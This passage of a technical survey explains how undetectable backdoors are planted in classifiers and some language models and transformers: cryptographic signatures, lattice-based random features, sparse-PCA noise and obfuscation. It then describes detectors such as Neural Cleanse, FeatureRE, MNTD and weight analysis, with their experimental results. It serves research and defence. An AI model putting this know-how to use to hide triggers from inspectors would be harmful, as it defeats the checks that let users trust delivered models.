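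Reading the network could expose this backdoor. The proof guarantees that nobody can find an input that sets off the checker, but the checker is visible in the network, and honest training doesn't produce one. A user who had fixed the architecture in advance would notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checkers fit into a network only four layers deep, which would look more natural inside a large model, but they do not prove that such a checker is hidden. A user who found it would have good reason to reject the network, even though they couldn't make it misbehave.

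The result therefore applies most directly to users with black-box access, such as customers who use a fine-tuned language model through an interface. The provider could run the checker as ordinary software alongside the model, without changing its weights.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from a user who reads every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of m features:

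φ_i(x) = cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i))

Here ⟨g_i, x⟩ is the sum of the input's components, weighted by g_i. The method draws the weights in g_i from a normal distribution and the shift b_i uniformly between 0 and 1. Training leaves these fixed and sets only the output weights w_i. The classifier returns the sign of Σ w_i φ_i(x).

Snoogle changes how the g_i come about. It first picks a secret vector bk, which is zero in most components. It then draws each g_i in such a way that ⟨g_i, bk⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 7.5. To activate the backdoor, it adds bk to the input. This moves the angle inside every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, and a half-turn reverses the sign of a cosine:

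φ_i(x + bk) ≈ −φ_i(x)

Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, and the decision flips. This works for almost any output weights, so Snoogle can train them honestly. The proof requires that inputs not be extremely close to the boundary between the two answers.

A tester who plotted the g_i along the secret direction would see evenly spaced bands, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In directions at right angles to it, the points form an ordinary bell curve. The tester doesn't know the secret direction, and a high-dimensional space has far too many directions to try.

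The formal argument shows that a backdoor detector could also be used to tell whether a set of vectors is normal or "pancakes". The unidentified vectors are used as the g_i in a network whose output weights are trained honestly. If the detector can tell whether the finished network is backdoored, it has also identified the vectors. Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and two colleagues proved in 2021 that an efficient way to distinguish the two kinds of vectors would give an efficient quantum algorithm for hard problems on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the problems involve finding unusually short steps between its points. New encryption standards intended to withstand quantum computers rely on problems of the same family.

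The theorem describes behaviour as the parameters grow, so it does not by itself establish what size is safe. Security depends on the number of nonzero components in bk. In the earlier example of an input with a million components, the formula d^ε gave a change of about 4. However, a secret spread over four components is a very small lattice problem, and the proof gives little reason to think it is hard. Practical lattice schemes use secrets with several hundred components or more. With 500 nonzero components, the length of bk would be about 45, still far below the 1,000 or so for a natural adversarial example.

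Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The difference between an application and its cleaned version is the key bk, so anyone who sees one such pair learns the key and can confirm the tampering by checking whether the values ⟨g_i, bk⟩ cluster around half-integers. The bank could not detect the backdoor on delivery, but it might be able to prove that the backdoor exists after catching one customer who used it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

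Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with numpy and scipy, two free, widely used scientific computing packages. They found no evidence of a detectable difference between backdoored and clean networks in the weights or the outputs. The useful finding is that the attack needs no specialized cryptographic software. Passing a few statistical tests adds little to the proof, and most of the tests used an approximation of the pancake distribution that is quicker to describe than the exact one.

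#### Does the key give its owner any power?

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the random-features backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. Snoogle's customers would therefore not need its help if they could obtain the network.

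This is consistent with the much larger figure, around √d, given for the changes that produce natural adversarial examples. That figure comes from a general argument that almost every input has an adversarial example within roughly that distance, whatever the classifier. A particular network can have much closer ones.

The objection does not affect the proof of undetectability. The backdoor also remains somewhat convenient for Snoogle, because the same bk works on nearly every input. But the result looks more like a weakness of this kind of network than a secret power. An attack that succeeded on backdoored networks and failed on honest ones could be used to detect the backdoor, so if the proof holds, honest networks of this kind must be about equally easy to fool.

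### Towards the networks that people use

The white-box result applies to networks whose hidden layer is not trained, which few users order. Several groups have tried to extend it to more realistic models, but each has had to make compromises.

In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues showed how to plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, no efficient test can tell their scrambled versions apart. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the method converts a network into a circuit of logical operations, plants the backdoor there, and converts the result back into a network. The method applies to classifiers and some language models.

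Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this kind of obfuscation is still far too slow to use, and that the honest networks in the comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them rather contrived. A user who ordered an ordinary network would have good reason to question an obfuscated one.

Also in 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the standard design for language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient tester can trigger the hidden behaviour, even with white-box access, but the backdoor falls short of full white-box undetectability. The signature backdoor has a similar limitation.

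#### Sparse Backdoor

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from an image classifier that someone has already trained. Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, relies on a statistical problem called sparse PCA. Imagine a cloud of random points in d dimensions. Either the cloud is equally wide in every direction, or it is slightly wider along one secret direction that involves only k of the d coordinates. In symbols, the task is to distinguish

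N(0, I) from N(0, I + θss^T)

where s is the secret direction and θ is the additional variance along it. Experts believe that no efficient method can do this when k is at most about √d and θ is small enough. The main support for this belief is a link to the planted clique problem, in which someone has secretly added a group of mutual friends to a large random network of friendships and the solver has to tell that it is there. Goldwasser and colleagues had already used sparse PCA for a second white-box backdoor, in a network with one layer of random weights.

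A trained network's weights do not follow a known random distribution, so there is no obvious "clean" cloud for comparison. Choudhary and colleagues create one by adding noise. In the final layers of the network, they replace selected columns of weights w with

w̃ = w + η + ξs

where η is random noise and ξ is a random amount of the secret direction. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels. It pushes the network's internal features along s, and the altered columns carry the signal through to the attacker's target class.

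The proof compares this network with a reference that adds only noise to w, giving w + η. A tester who knows w can subtract it, but must then solve a sparse-PCA problem, deciding whether the remaining noise has slightly more variance in one secret direction.

The researchers tested three kinds of network on the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (German road signs). The figures are averages over ten runs.

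| Images | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate | Same trigger, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.9% |
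| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 11.6% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 2.8% |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 1.2% |

The Vision Transformers lost little accuracy, but the other six networks lost between 5.9 and 9.1 points. The noise-only reference networks stayed within 0.2 points of the originals. On SVHN, the ResNet-18 reference scored 94.3%, varying by about 0.3 points between runs, while the backdoored version averaged 85.2%. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test that would separate most of these pairs, so the loss is a problem for the claim of undetectability as well as for the attacker's chances of passing an acceptance test. The theorem concerns the limit of very wide layers, and these networks are probably too small for it to apply.

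Success on road signs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points for all three networks, although an attacker could discard the failures. Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data cut the success rate on the GTSRB ResNet-18 from 60.8% to 21.9%, but success on the CIFAR-10 ConvNet and Vision Transformer stayed at 99% or more.

Choudhary and colleagues also ran three published detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on the backdoored and reference networks. The share of backdoored networks flagged minus the share of reference networks flagged averaged 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. With so few networks of each kind, random guessing could easily produce a difference of that size. The detectors did worse than a simple accuracy check would have done on the convolutional networks.

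The choice of reference is the weakest part of the argument. Eggen and colleagues object that pre-trained weights with added noise are not something that would occur naturally. Choudhary and colleagues answer in advance that this does not matter. The noise-only network gives the same answers as the original, so it is harmless, and a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm. (In the experiments, the two networks gave the same answer on 97.2% to 99.97% of images, depending on the configuration.)

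That reply is fair if the question is whether a network contains a backdoor, but a user has to decide whether to deploy it. A user with a copy of the public original could see that the provider had added noise to the final layers, which an honest provider has no obvious reason to do. The user could then reject the network without learning whether the noise concealed anything. The proof would be more troubling if providers routinely added noise, or if the user had no original for comparison.

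The guarantee is also weaker than in the lattice construction. The tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the proof doesn't establish how fast. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that known algorithms for sparse PCA rule out the very fast decline that cryptographers normally require.

#### Using directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference, but they have no proof. A network that can tell deer from horses must have an internal direction that separates the two. Their attack finds such a direction and amplifies it in the weights, then computes a faint trigger that pushes images along it. To do this, they temporarily add a layer, then merge it into the output layer so that the architecture looks normal.

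The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes on ResNet18 and Vision Transformer networks, using everyday photographs and three kinds of medical image. The trigger succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time. In the clearest case, it made a Vision Transformer mistake one type of white blood cell for another 89% of the time, compared with 0% on a clean network. Accuracy on images without the trigger remained at 99%. In other cases the backdoor contributed little. A trigger meant to make the network mistake cars for trucks worked 95% of the time on the backdoored network and 91% on the clean one, so it was mostly an ordinary adversarial example. Accuracy without the trigger usually fell by a few points at most, but one ResNet18 dropped from 93% to 84%.

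Eggen and colleagues conjecture that, for suitable settings, no practical test can detect the change. They reason that training leaves many strong directions in the weights anyway, and that nobody has a mathematical description of what trained weights should look like. But the sparse-PCA proof does not carry over, because the secret direction is no longer random and, as they acknowledge, a tester who knows the method can estimate it. They also assume that the user cannot train clean networks for comparison. The work is best read as a laboratory attack inspired by the proofs, with the limits of laboratory evidence.

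### Hidden even from unlimited computing power

All the guarantees so far apply to efficient tests. Bogdanov and colleagues prove one that applies to every test, however long it runs. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three constraints:

- **The first layer is random and compresses the input.** It multiplies n input values by an m × n matrix A, with m much smaller than n. The entries come from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
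- **The later layers roughly preserve distances.** Inputs that are far apart when they enter these layers must not end up almost on top of each other, and close ones must not end up far apart. The technical term is bi-Lipschitz.
- **The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range**, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The backdoor is a secret vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1. The provider chooses z first, and then draws the rows of A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

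A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the first layer barely registers the change from x to x + z, and the later layers give nearly the same output for both.

This works because honest matrices have such vectors too. There are 2^n possible choices of z, and a matrix that compresses its input strongly sends some of them very close to zero by chance. Finding one is hard, but the provider does not have to search, because it picks the vector before the matrix. The procedure slightly favours matrices with many such vectors. Most of the proof shows that the number varies little between random matrices, so the bias is small.

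The theorem bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, which is the largest advantage any test can have, at roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Even a user with unlimited computing power, who could list every z that A sends close to zero, could not tell whether the provider had planted one of them. This part of the theorem does not assume that any problem is hard to solve, so no future advance in codebreaking can invalidate it. In these respects, "statistically undetectable" is a stronger guarantee than the 2022 one.

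It is weaker in another respect, because the 2022 definition requires a negligible advantage and √(m/n) shrinks much more slowly than that. With a million inputs and a first layer of 1,000 values, √(m/n) is about 3%. Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of about this order.

Here the hardness assumption is used differently, to make the key valuable. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as the smallest gap that an efficient outsider can find between the outputs for two different inputs, divided by the largest gap that the key holder ever gets between the outputs for x and x + z. A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an ability that others lack. Under standard lattice assumptions, the strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m), so it can be very large. They say that the random-features backdoor has a strength below 1 by an equivalent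 measure.

However, the key holder can only make the network overlook one particular pattern of changes. This could help the provider slip an altered input past a system that should notice the alteration, but the provider cannot choose the network's answer. For example, it could not make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign or approve a loan it would otherwise refuse. In the terms of the acceptance test, the backdoor achieves the provider's first goal and only a small part of the second. Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open problem.

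They also built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a simple classifier can then label with about 89% accuracy. They chose embeddings because an ordinary ten-class classifier reduces its input to ten numbers at the end, which would violate the second constraint. The embeddings of a boot and a visibly altered version of it were much closer together than those of two different boots.

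The demonstration is too small for the theorem to guarantee much. With n = 784 and m = 256, √(m/n) is 0.57, which would allow a rather good detector, and 2^(n/m) is only about 8. In separate tests on single matrices with 100 columns, the planted vector came hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than anything three search algorithms found. These backdoors are far stronger than the theorem allows for and are no longer statistically hidden. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss them, but have not proved it.

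### When a defence is possible

Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu studied the opposite question, when a backdoor can be detected, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). In their game, an attacker changes a function's output on one input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. The defender tries to recognize the trigger when it arrives. A class of functions is "defendable" if the defender can succeed with high enough probability. The defender has a chance only because the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

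The main positive result is that any class of functions that is efficiently learnable is also efficiently defendable. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs, which almost certainly do not include the trigger, and learns a new function from the outputs. If the two functions give different outputs for a new input, that input is suspicious. Defence can also be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees of moderate size. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small circuits.

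This is consistent with the impossibility proofs. Snoogle designs its triggers, so the rule that triggers must be random does not apply to it. The defender in the game also has an easier task, because it only has to spot a trigger in use, not certify a network in advance. Large neural networks can imitate general circuits, so the positive results probably do not cover everything that a provider could deliver. They may be more relevant to small models for narrow tasks, where relearning takes little computation, but users have less need to outsource those.

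### What the proofs imply for a delivered network

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted provider must assume it could have a backdoor. This follows directly for black-box users, because the signature construction works on any classifier with long enough inputs. Whether it follows for users who receive the weights depends on the network.

| What the user receives | What the proofs establish |
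|---|---|
| Access through an interface | A provider can hide a backdoor from every efficient test |
| A network with a random, untrained hidden layer | White-box undetectable backdoors exist, though the key may add little |
| A deep network that meets the three constraints of Bogdanov and colleagues | No test can do much better than guess if m/n is very small, but the provider cannot choose the answer |
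| An ordinary image classifier | A proof exists only for comparison with a noise-added reference |
| An ordinary language model, with its weights | The known white-box proof needs the honest model to contain obfuscated circuits |

The last two rows describe most of what people buy. Nobody has proved that a provider can hide a backdoor from white-box tests in a network whose layers were all trained in the ordinary way. In the lattice construction, for example, further training would change the g_i, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not know whether the backdoor would survive. Nobody has proved that such a backdoor is impossible either. The lack of a proof that one can be hidden offers little reassurance, because the main obstacle to proving it is that trained weights are hard to describe mathematically.

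Where a proof applies, an efficient test would give almost the same results whether or not the provider had planted the kind of backdoor it covers, so passing the test is no evidence against that kind. Passing is still evidence against cruder backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that attacks based on poisoned data usually leave detectable traces. A user who runs a good detector therefore forces a dishonest provider to use a more sophisticated method, which may not exist for that network. The proofs also do not rule out defences that work without detection, such as adding noise to inputs or controlling the random numbers used in training.

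An advance in codebreaking, whether by people or by AI, would weaken some of these results but not others. Fast factoring would break RSA signatures, but a provider could switch to another scheme, since the signature construction needs only one-way functions. Fast factoring would also not affect the lattice problems behind the random-features backdoor. An efficient algorithm for those lattice problems would remove the known reason to think that backdoor is undetectable. It would not expose the statistically hidden backdoor, although outsiders might then be able to find vectors as good as the provider's secret z. Sparse Backdoor depends on the hardness of sparse PCA and planted clique, so its guarantee could fail while lattice cryptography remained secure, or the reverse.

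When a backdoor's undetectability rests on a computational guarantee, a user who keeps a copy of the weights can test it again whenever someone finds a better algorithm. The provider can use a stronger scheme for its next customer, but it cannot strengthen the backdoor in weights it has already delivered.

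## Laboratory tests of detectors for image classifiers

The proofs leave open whether a provider could hide a backdoor in an ordinary image classifier from a user who holds all the weights. For these networks the evidence comes from experiments. Researchers plant backdoors in some networks, train others honestly, and count how many of each a detector identifies correctly. The main kinds of check differ in what they demand of the user:

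| Check | Clean images | Other networks for comparison | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for a small patch that acts as a trigger | A labelled set | None | Seconds per class for a small network, days in all for a large one with thousands of classes |
| Stimulating single neurons | A few per class | None | Grows with the number of neurons |
| Searching for a trigger through the network's internal features | About ten per class | None | More per search, because the user also trains a network that alters images |
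| Training a classifier to judge networks by their answers | About 2% as many as the provider trained on | Many rough ones, clean and backdoored | High at first, then ten queries per network |
| Weight analysis | None | From about 20 to several hundred | High if the user has to train the other networks, then little |

### Neural Cleanse

A backdoor can make a network classify almost every picture as a truck when the same small sticker is added. In a network without a backdoor, a picture of a dog needs extensive changes before the network classifies it as a truck, and the changes that work on one dog may not work on another. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) tests for this difference. For each class, the user looks for the smallest patch that makes the network put every image in that class, then checks whether one class needs a much smaller patch than the others.

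A patch consists of a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern's colour replaces the original. Adding the patch to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For a suspected target class t, the user searches for the m and Δ that minimize, over the clean images,

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the network's output, and ℓ is a loss that is large when that output is not t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. Without the penalty on |m|, the search could cover the whole picture with a truck. λ sets the weight given to a small mask relative to a reliable one, and Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the patch worked on more than 99% of images. The search needs white-box access because it uses the weights to calculate how each pixel affects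 the score for t.

The user repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes of the masks. The comparison uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances between each mask size and the median mask size. One tiny mask barely changes it, whereas it would inflate a standard deviation. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

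The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

The following figures are invented. They show a network with ten classes and a backdoor that leads to class 7.

| Class | Mask size in pixels | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
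| 0 | 52 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 61 | 5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 47 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 58 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 55 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 64 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 50 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 12 | 44 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 57 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 60 | 4 | 0.6 |

The median mask size is 56 pixels and the MAD is 4.5, so a mask has to be about 13 pixels smaller than the median to count as suspicious. Class 7's mask is far below that cutoff. But if the provider had used a larger trigger, so that class 7 needed a mask of 44 pixels, its index would be 1.8 and the network would pass.

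The method cannot work on a network with only two classes, such as the bank's loan classifier. Two values are always equally far from their median, so both classes get an index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however different their masks are.

Papers sometimes overinterpret the threshold. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), for instance, says that a network with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. The 95% comes from the normal distribution, where about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. If mask sizes followed that distribution, a clean class would fall below this range about 2% of the time, and a clean network with ten classes would have at least one such class about 20% of the time. Mask sizes may not follow it, so the 20% is not a reliable false-alarm rate either. *Stealthy Backdoors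 as Compression Artifacts* (2021) calls the choice of threshold somewhat arbitrary and instead reports AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.

#### The original results

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Of the six pairs, one classified digits, one classified German road signs and four recognized faces. All the backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. In one backdoored face network with 1,283 classes, the method flagged the backdoor's target class but also 23 classes that were not targets.

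In the four networks with BadNets-style backdoors, the recovered patch appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. In the other two, which were backdoored with a different attack, the recovered patch was in the wrong place and much smaller than the real trigger, with a mask size of 311 against the trigger's 3,481 in one case. It still activated the neurons that the real trigger did. A user can therefore find a patch that works without learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

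Searching the network with 1,283 classes took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the promising ones reduced this to 1.3 hours. For the largest networks, a full search could take 17 days. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes a faster method, K-Arm, which concentrates on classes whose masks are shrinking quickly. It reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with older methods. Networks that locate several objects in a picture are harder to scan, because the search must also cover where the trigger goes and which object it affects. Older scanners took about 50 hours to scan each one.

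The paper also reported where the method stopped working:

- **Large triggers.** On road signs, the index fell below 2 when the trigger covered more than about a fifth of the image.
- **Many target classes.** Detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 road-sign classes had their own backdoor, because small masks were no longer unusual. A network that reads every triggered digit as the next one up, as in one of Gu and colleagues' experiments, has a backdoor into every class.
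- **Several triggers for one class.** With nine triggers, one run found only one. Running the search and repairing the network three times reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.
- **Triggers that work only on certain classes.** The user has to search every pair of classes, which multiplies the work by the number of classes.

#### Later tests

Most later tests of Neural Cleanse were run by people who had designed a new attack and wanted to show that it would evade detection. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a backdoored network had a maximum anomaly index of 0.81, lower than the 1.32 of a clean one. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) used faint triggers on six datasets, and the index of the target class ranged from 0.09 to 1.76. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers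 Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) placed the backdoor in the architecture, and Neural Cleanse did not flag the true target class in any of the networks tested.

A backdoor can also stay inactive until the user compresses the network. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) studied one activated by quantization, which rounds the weights so that the network can run on a phone or other small device. Neural Cleanse generally passed the network as delivered, but after quantization its anomaly index was above 2, the threshold for flagging a backdoor, in four combinations of dataset and architecture. A user who plans to compress a network should therefore also test the compressed version, which takes little extra effort.

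The method can fail even on the triggers it was designed to find. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss a simple patch. It can also find a patch that works almost perfectly for a class without a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one of these patches looked like an aeroplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable classification. The paper proposes trying to repair the network and then checking whether the patch still works. The repair should disable a patch that exploits a planted backdoor, but not one that looks like an aeroplane.

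Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) applies it to a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, with 300 search steps per class, a fixed mask penalty and an extra penalty on ragged masks. The original method adjusted the mask penalty during the search. Results reported for "Neural Cleanse" in two papers may therefore come from rather different searches, and researchers presenting an attack have little incentive to find the settings that would detect it.

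### Stimulating neurons

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), also from 2019, tests individual neurons. The user runs a few clean images through the network, artificially raises the activity of one neuron at a time, and looks for a neuron that makes the network choose the same class whatever the image shows. The user then searches for an input pattern that activates this neuron. If the pattern works as a trigger, the network is suspect.

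Reese and colleagues say that methods of this type can identify the mechanism of a backdoor more precisely than a search over pixels, but need a lot of computation on networks with many neurons. They also produce false alarms when a neuron responds to a strong natural feature of a class. A later method called Ex-Ray tries to filter these out. It finds the internal features that distinguish two classes in clean images, then checks whether the suspected trigger changes the same features. If it does, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as a natural difference between the classes. Adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of ABS by 17–41% and that of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

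### FeatureRE and UNICORN

Neural Cleanse assumes the trigger is a fixed pattern covering a small part of the image. Some attacks bend the whole picture slightly, apply a photo filter, or use a different pattern for each image. These change almost every pixel, so there is no small mask to find.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looked for regularity in the network's internal activity instead. In the backdoored networks they examined, a small set of neurons took nearly the same values on most triggered images, whatever else was in the picture. In geometric terms, the triggered images lie close to a hyperplane, a flat surface in the high-dimensional space of possible activity. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network at its last convolutional layer, where it has already turned the pixels into abstract features. It then searches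 for two things together: a function that alters images and a mask that selects internal features. The search has to satisfy three limits:

- The altered images must stay close to the originals.
- The selected features must have similar values in all the altered images.
- The mask must cover at most 5% of the features.

FeatureRE reports a backdoor if fixing the selected features at these values makes the network choose the target class more than 80% of the time. It needs about ten clean images per class, and its accuracy fell considerably with fewer.

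The researchers compared FeatureRE with older methods on CIFAR-10, using 20 clean and 20 backdoored networks for each type of trigger, so random guessing would be right half the time on average.

| Trigger | ABS | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, as in BadNets | 95% | 100% | 98% |
| Photo filter | 83% | 50% | 93% |
| Slight warping of the image (WaNet) | 78% | 73% | 93% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 58% | 55% | 95% |

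The older methods worked very well on the patches they were built for, but two of their results on other triggers were close to guessing. FeatureRE averaged 93% accuracy, including tests on two other datasets. The samples are small, though. FeatureRE caught 18 of the 20 networks with a photo-filter trigger, so its true detection rate for that trigger could plausibly be from about 70% to 99%.

A year later, much the same group generalized the search again. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, observed that an attacker can put a trigger into an image after converting it into another form, such as a filtered version or a different numerical encoding. If φ is the conversion and φ⁻¹ reverses it, a triggered image is

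x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

where t is the trigger pattern. When φ leaves the image unchanged, this reduces to the formula in Neural Cleanse. UNICORN uses two small neural networks to approximate φ and its reverse, and optimizes them along with m and t. Since such a flexible search could turn any picture into almost anything, it requires the result to look like the original. It also requires the suspected backdoor features to determine the answer even when combined with the ordinary features of a different image.

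The triggers that UNICORN recovered from networks with eight kinds of backdoor worked 95.6% of the time on average. This figure is not a detection rate. A detector also has to recognize clean networks as clean, and a more flexible search has more ways to make a clean network misclassify images.

In the newest comparison, from 2026, Choudhary and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN did little better than guessing at detecting Sparse Backdoor, but the researchers had designed that attack themselves.

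### Judging a network by its answers

In the methods so far, a researcher decides what a backdoor should look like. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, let a second classifier learn it from examples. Their system, MNTD, works in three steps:

1. The user trains many "shadow" networks for the same task on a small clean dataset. Some are clean, and the others have backdoors with randomly chosen triggers and target behaviour, so that the detector does not learn only one kind.
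2. The user feeds a fixed set of inputs to every shadow network and trains a classifier to recognize the backdoored ones from their outputs. The inputs start as random ones, and the training adjusts them along with the classifier until the outputs are as informative as possible.
3. The user feeds the same inputs to the delivered network and gives the outputs to the classifier.

The last step requires only black-box access if the network reports a probability for each class. The shadow networks can be much less accurate than the delivered one. With ten inputs and a clean dataset 2% as large as the provider's, MNTD had an average AUC of 97% across tests on images, speech, text and tables of data. It also did well on kinds of attack that were not in its training examples.

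MNTD was less accurate in Wang, Mei and colleagues' 2022 comparison, where it judged 80% of 40 networks correctly, half of which had warping triggers. FeatureRE scored 95% on the same task. The researchers attribute the difference to MNTD's dependence on its training examples, which is plausible, but they also developed FeatureRE.

### Weight analysis

In weight analysis, the user calculates statistics of each layer's weights and gives them to a classifier trained on networks known to be clean or backdoored. Reese and colleagues list simple statistics, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, as well as histograms and singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions, and a backdoor might make the stretch in one direction unusually strong.

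Comparing the weights themselves is harder because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes where their weights appear in the file but does not change the network's answers. Two honest training runs from different random starts will generally put similar neurons in different positions. A classifier that relies on the 500th weight would then be comparing unrelated things, and a provider could also shuffle the neurons on purpose. Averages and singular values do not depend on the order. Methods that use individual weights can sort the weights in each layer by size, which gives a standard order but discards information about which neurons they connect.

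Reese and colleagues report how sorting affected a simple linear classifier:

| Networks | Starting weights | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST digits | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Vision Transformer, road signs | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| ResNet, TrojAI images | Pre-trained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision Transformer, TrojAI images | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

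Sorting the neurons helped a great deal when networks were trained from random weights. It made results worse when they were fine-tuned from pre-trained networks, probably because fine-tuning mostly leaves neurons in place, so the networks could already be compared in their original order. A user who has the public base model can also subtract its weights first, which leaves only the changes from fine-tuning.

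The user needs comparable networks because the statistics have no known normal values. An average weight of 0.02 could be typical for one architecture and unusual for another. For networks trained from random weights, these tests used 250 per task, half of them backdoored. In a simpler experiment with pictures of clothing, 20 networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95, and the AUC reached 0.99 when the trigger in the test differed from the one in training. These networks had only three or five layers. A customer who had to outsource the training of one large network can hardly train 20 more, so the method is better suited to a marketplace that screens many similar networks.

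One form of weight analysis can be done with only the delivered network. A universal trigger has to push every kind of image towards the target class, which tends to leave unusually large positive final-layer weights for that class. The user can add up the final-layer weights for each class and check for an outlier, much as Neural Cleanse compares masks. Normal variation differs between architectures, so a population of networks still helps in choosing the threshold.

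Detection also becomes harder as networks grow. A large network has more weights than its task needs, so a backdoor can spread over many small changes. Reese and colleagues found this trend in their experiments but advise caution, because a larger network also gives the classifier more statistics to learn from, which means it needs more examples. Even when weight analysis works, it returns only a probability, whereas trigger inversion returns a pattern that the user can try on other images and show to the provider.

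### Searching the training data

Two well-known methods detect poisoned training examples rather than poisoned networks. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) groups the training examples of each class by the internal activity they produce in the network. Poisoned examples tend to form a separate group because the network classifies them by the trigger rather than by the features of the class. The spectral signatures method, also from 2018, looks for examples that stand out along one direction in the same kind of internal activity.

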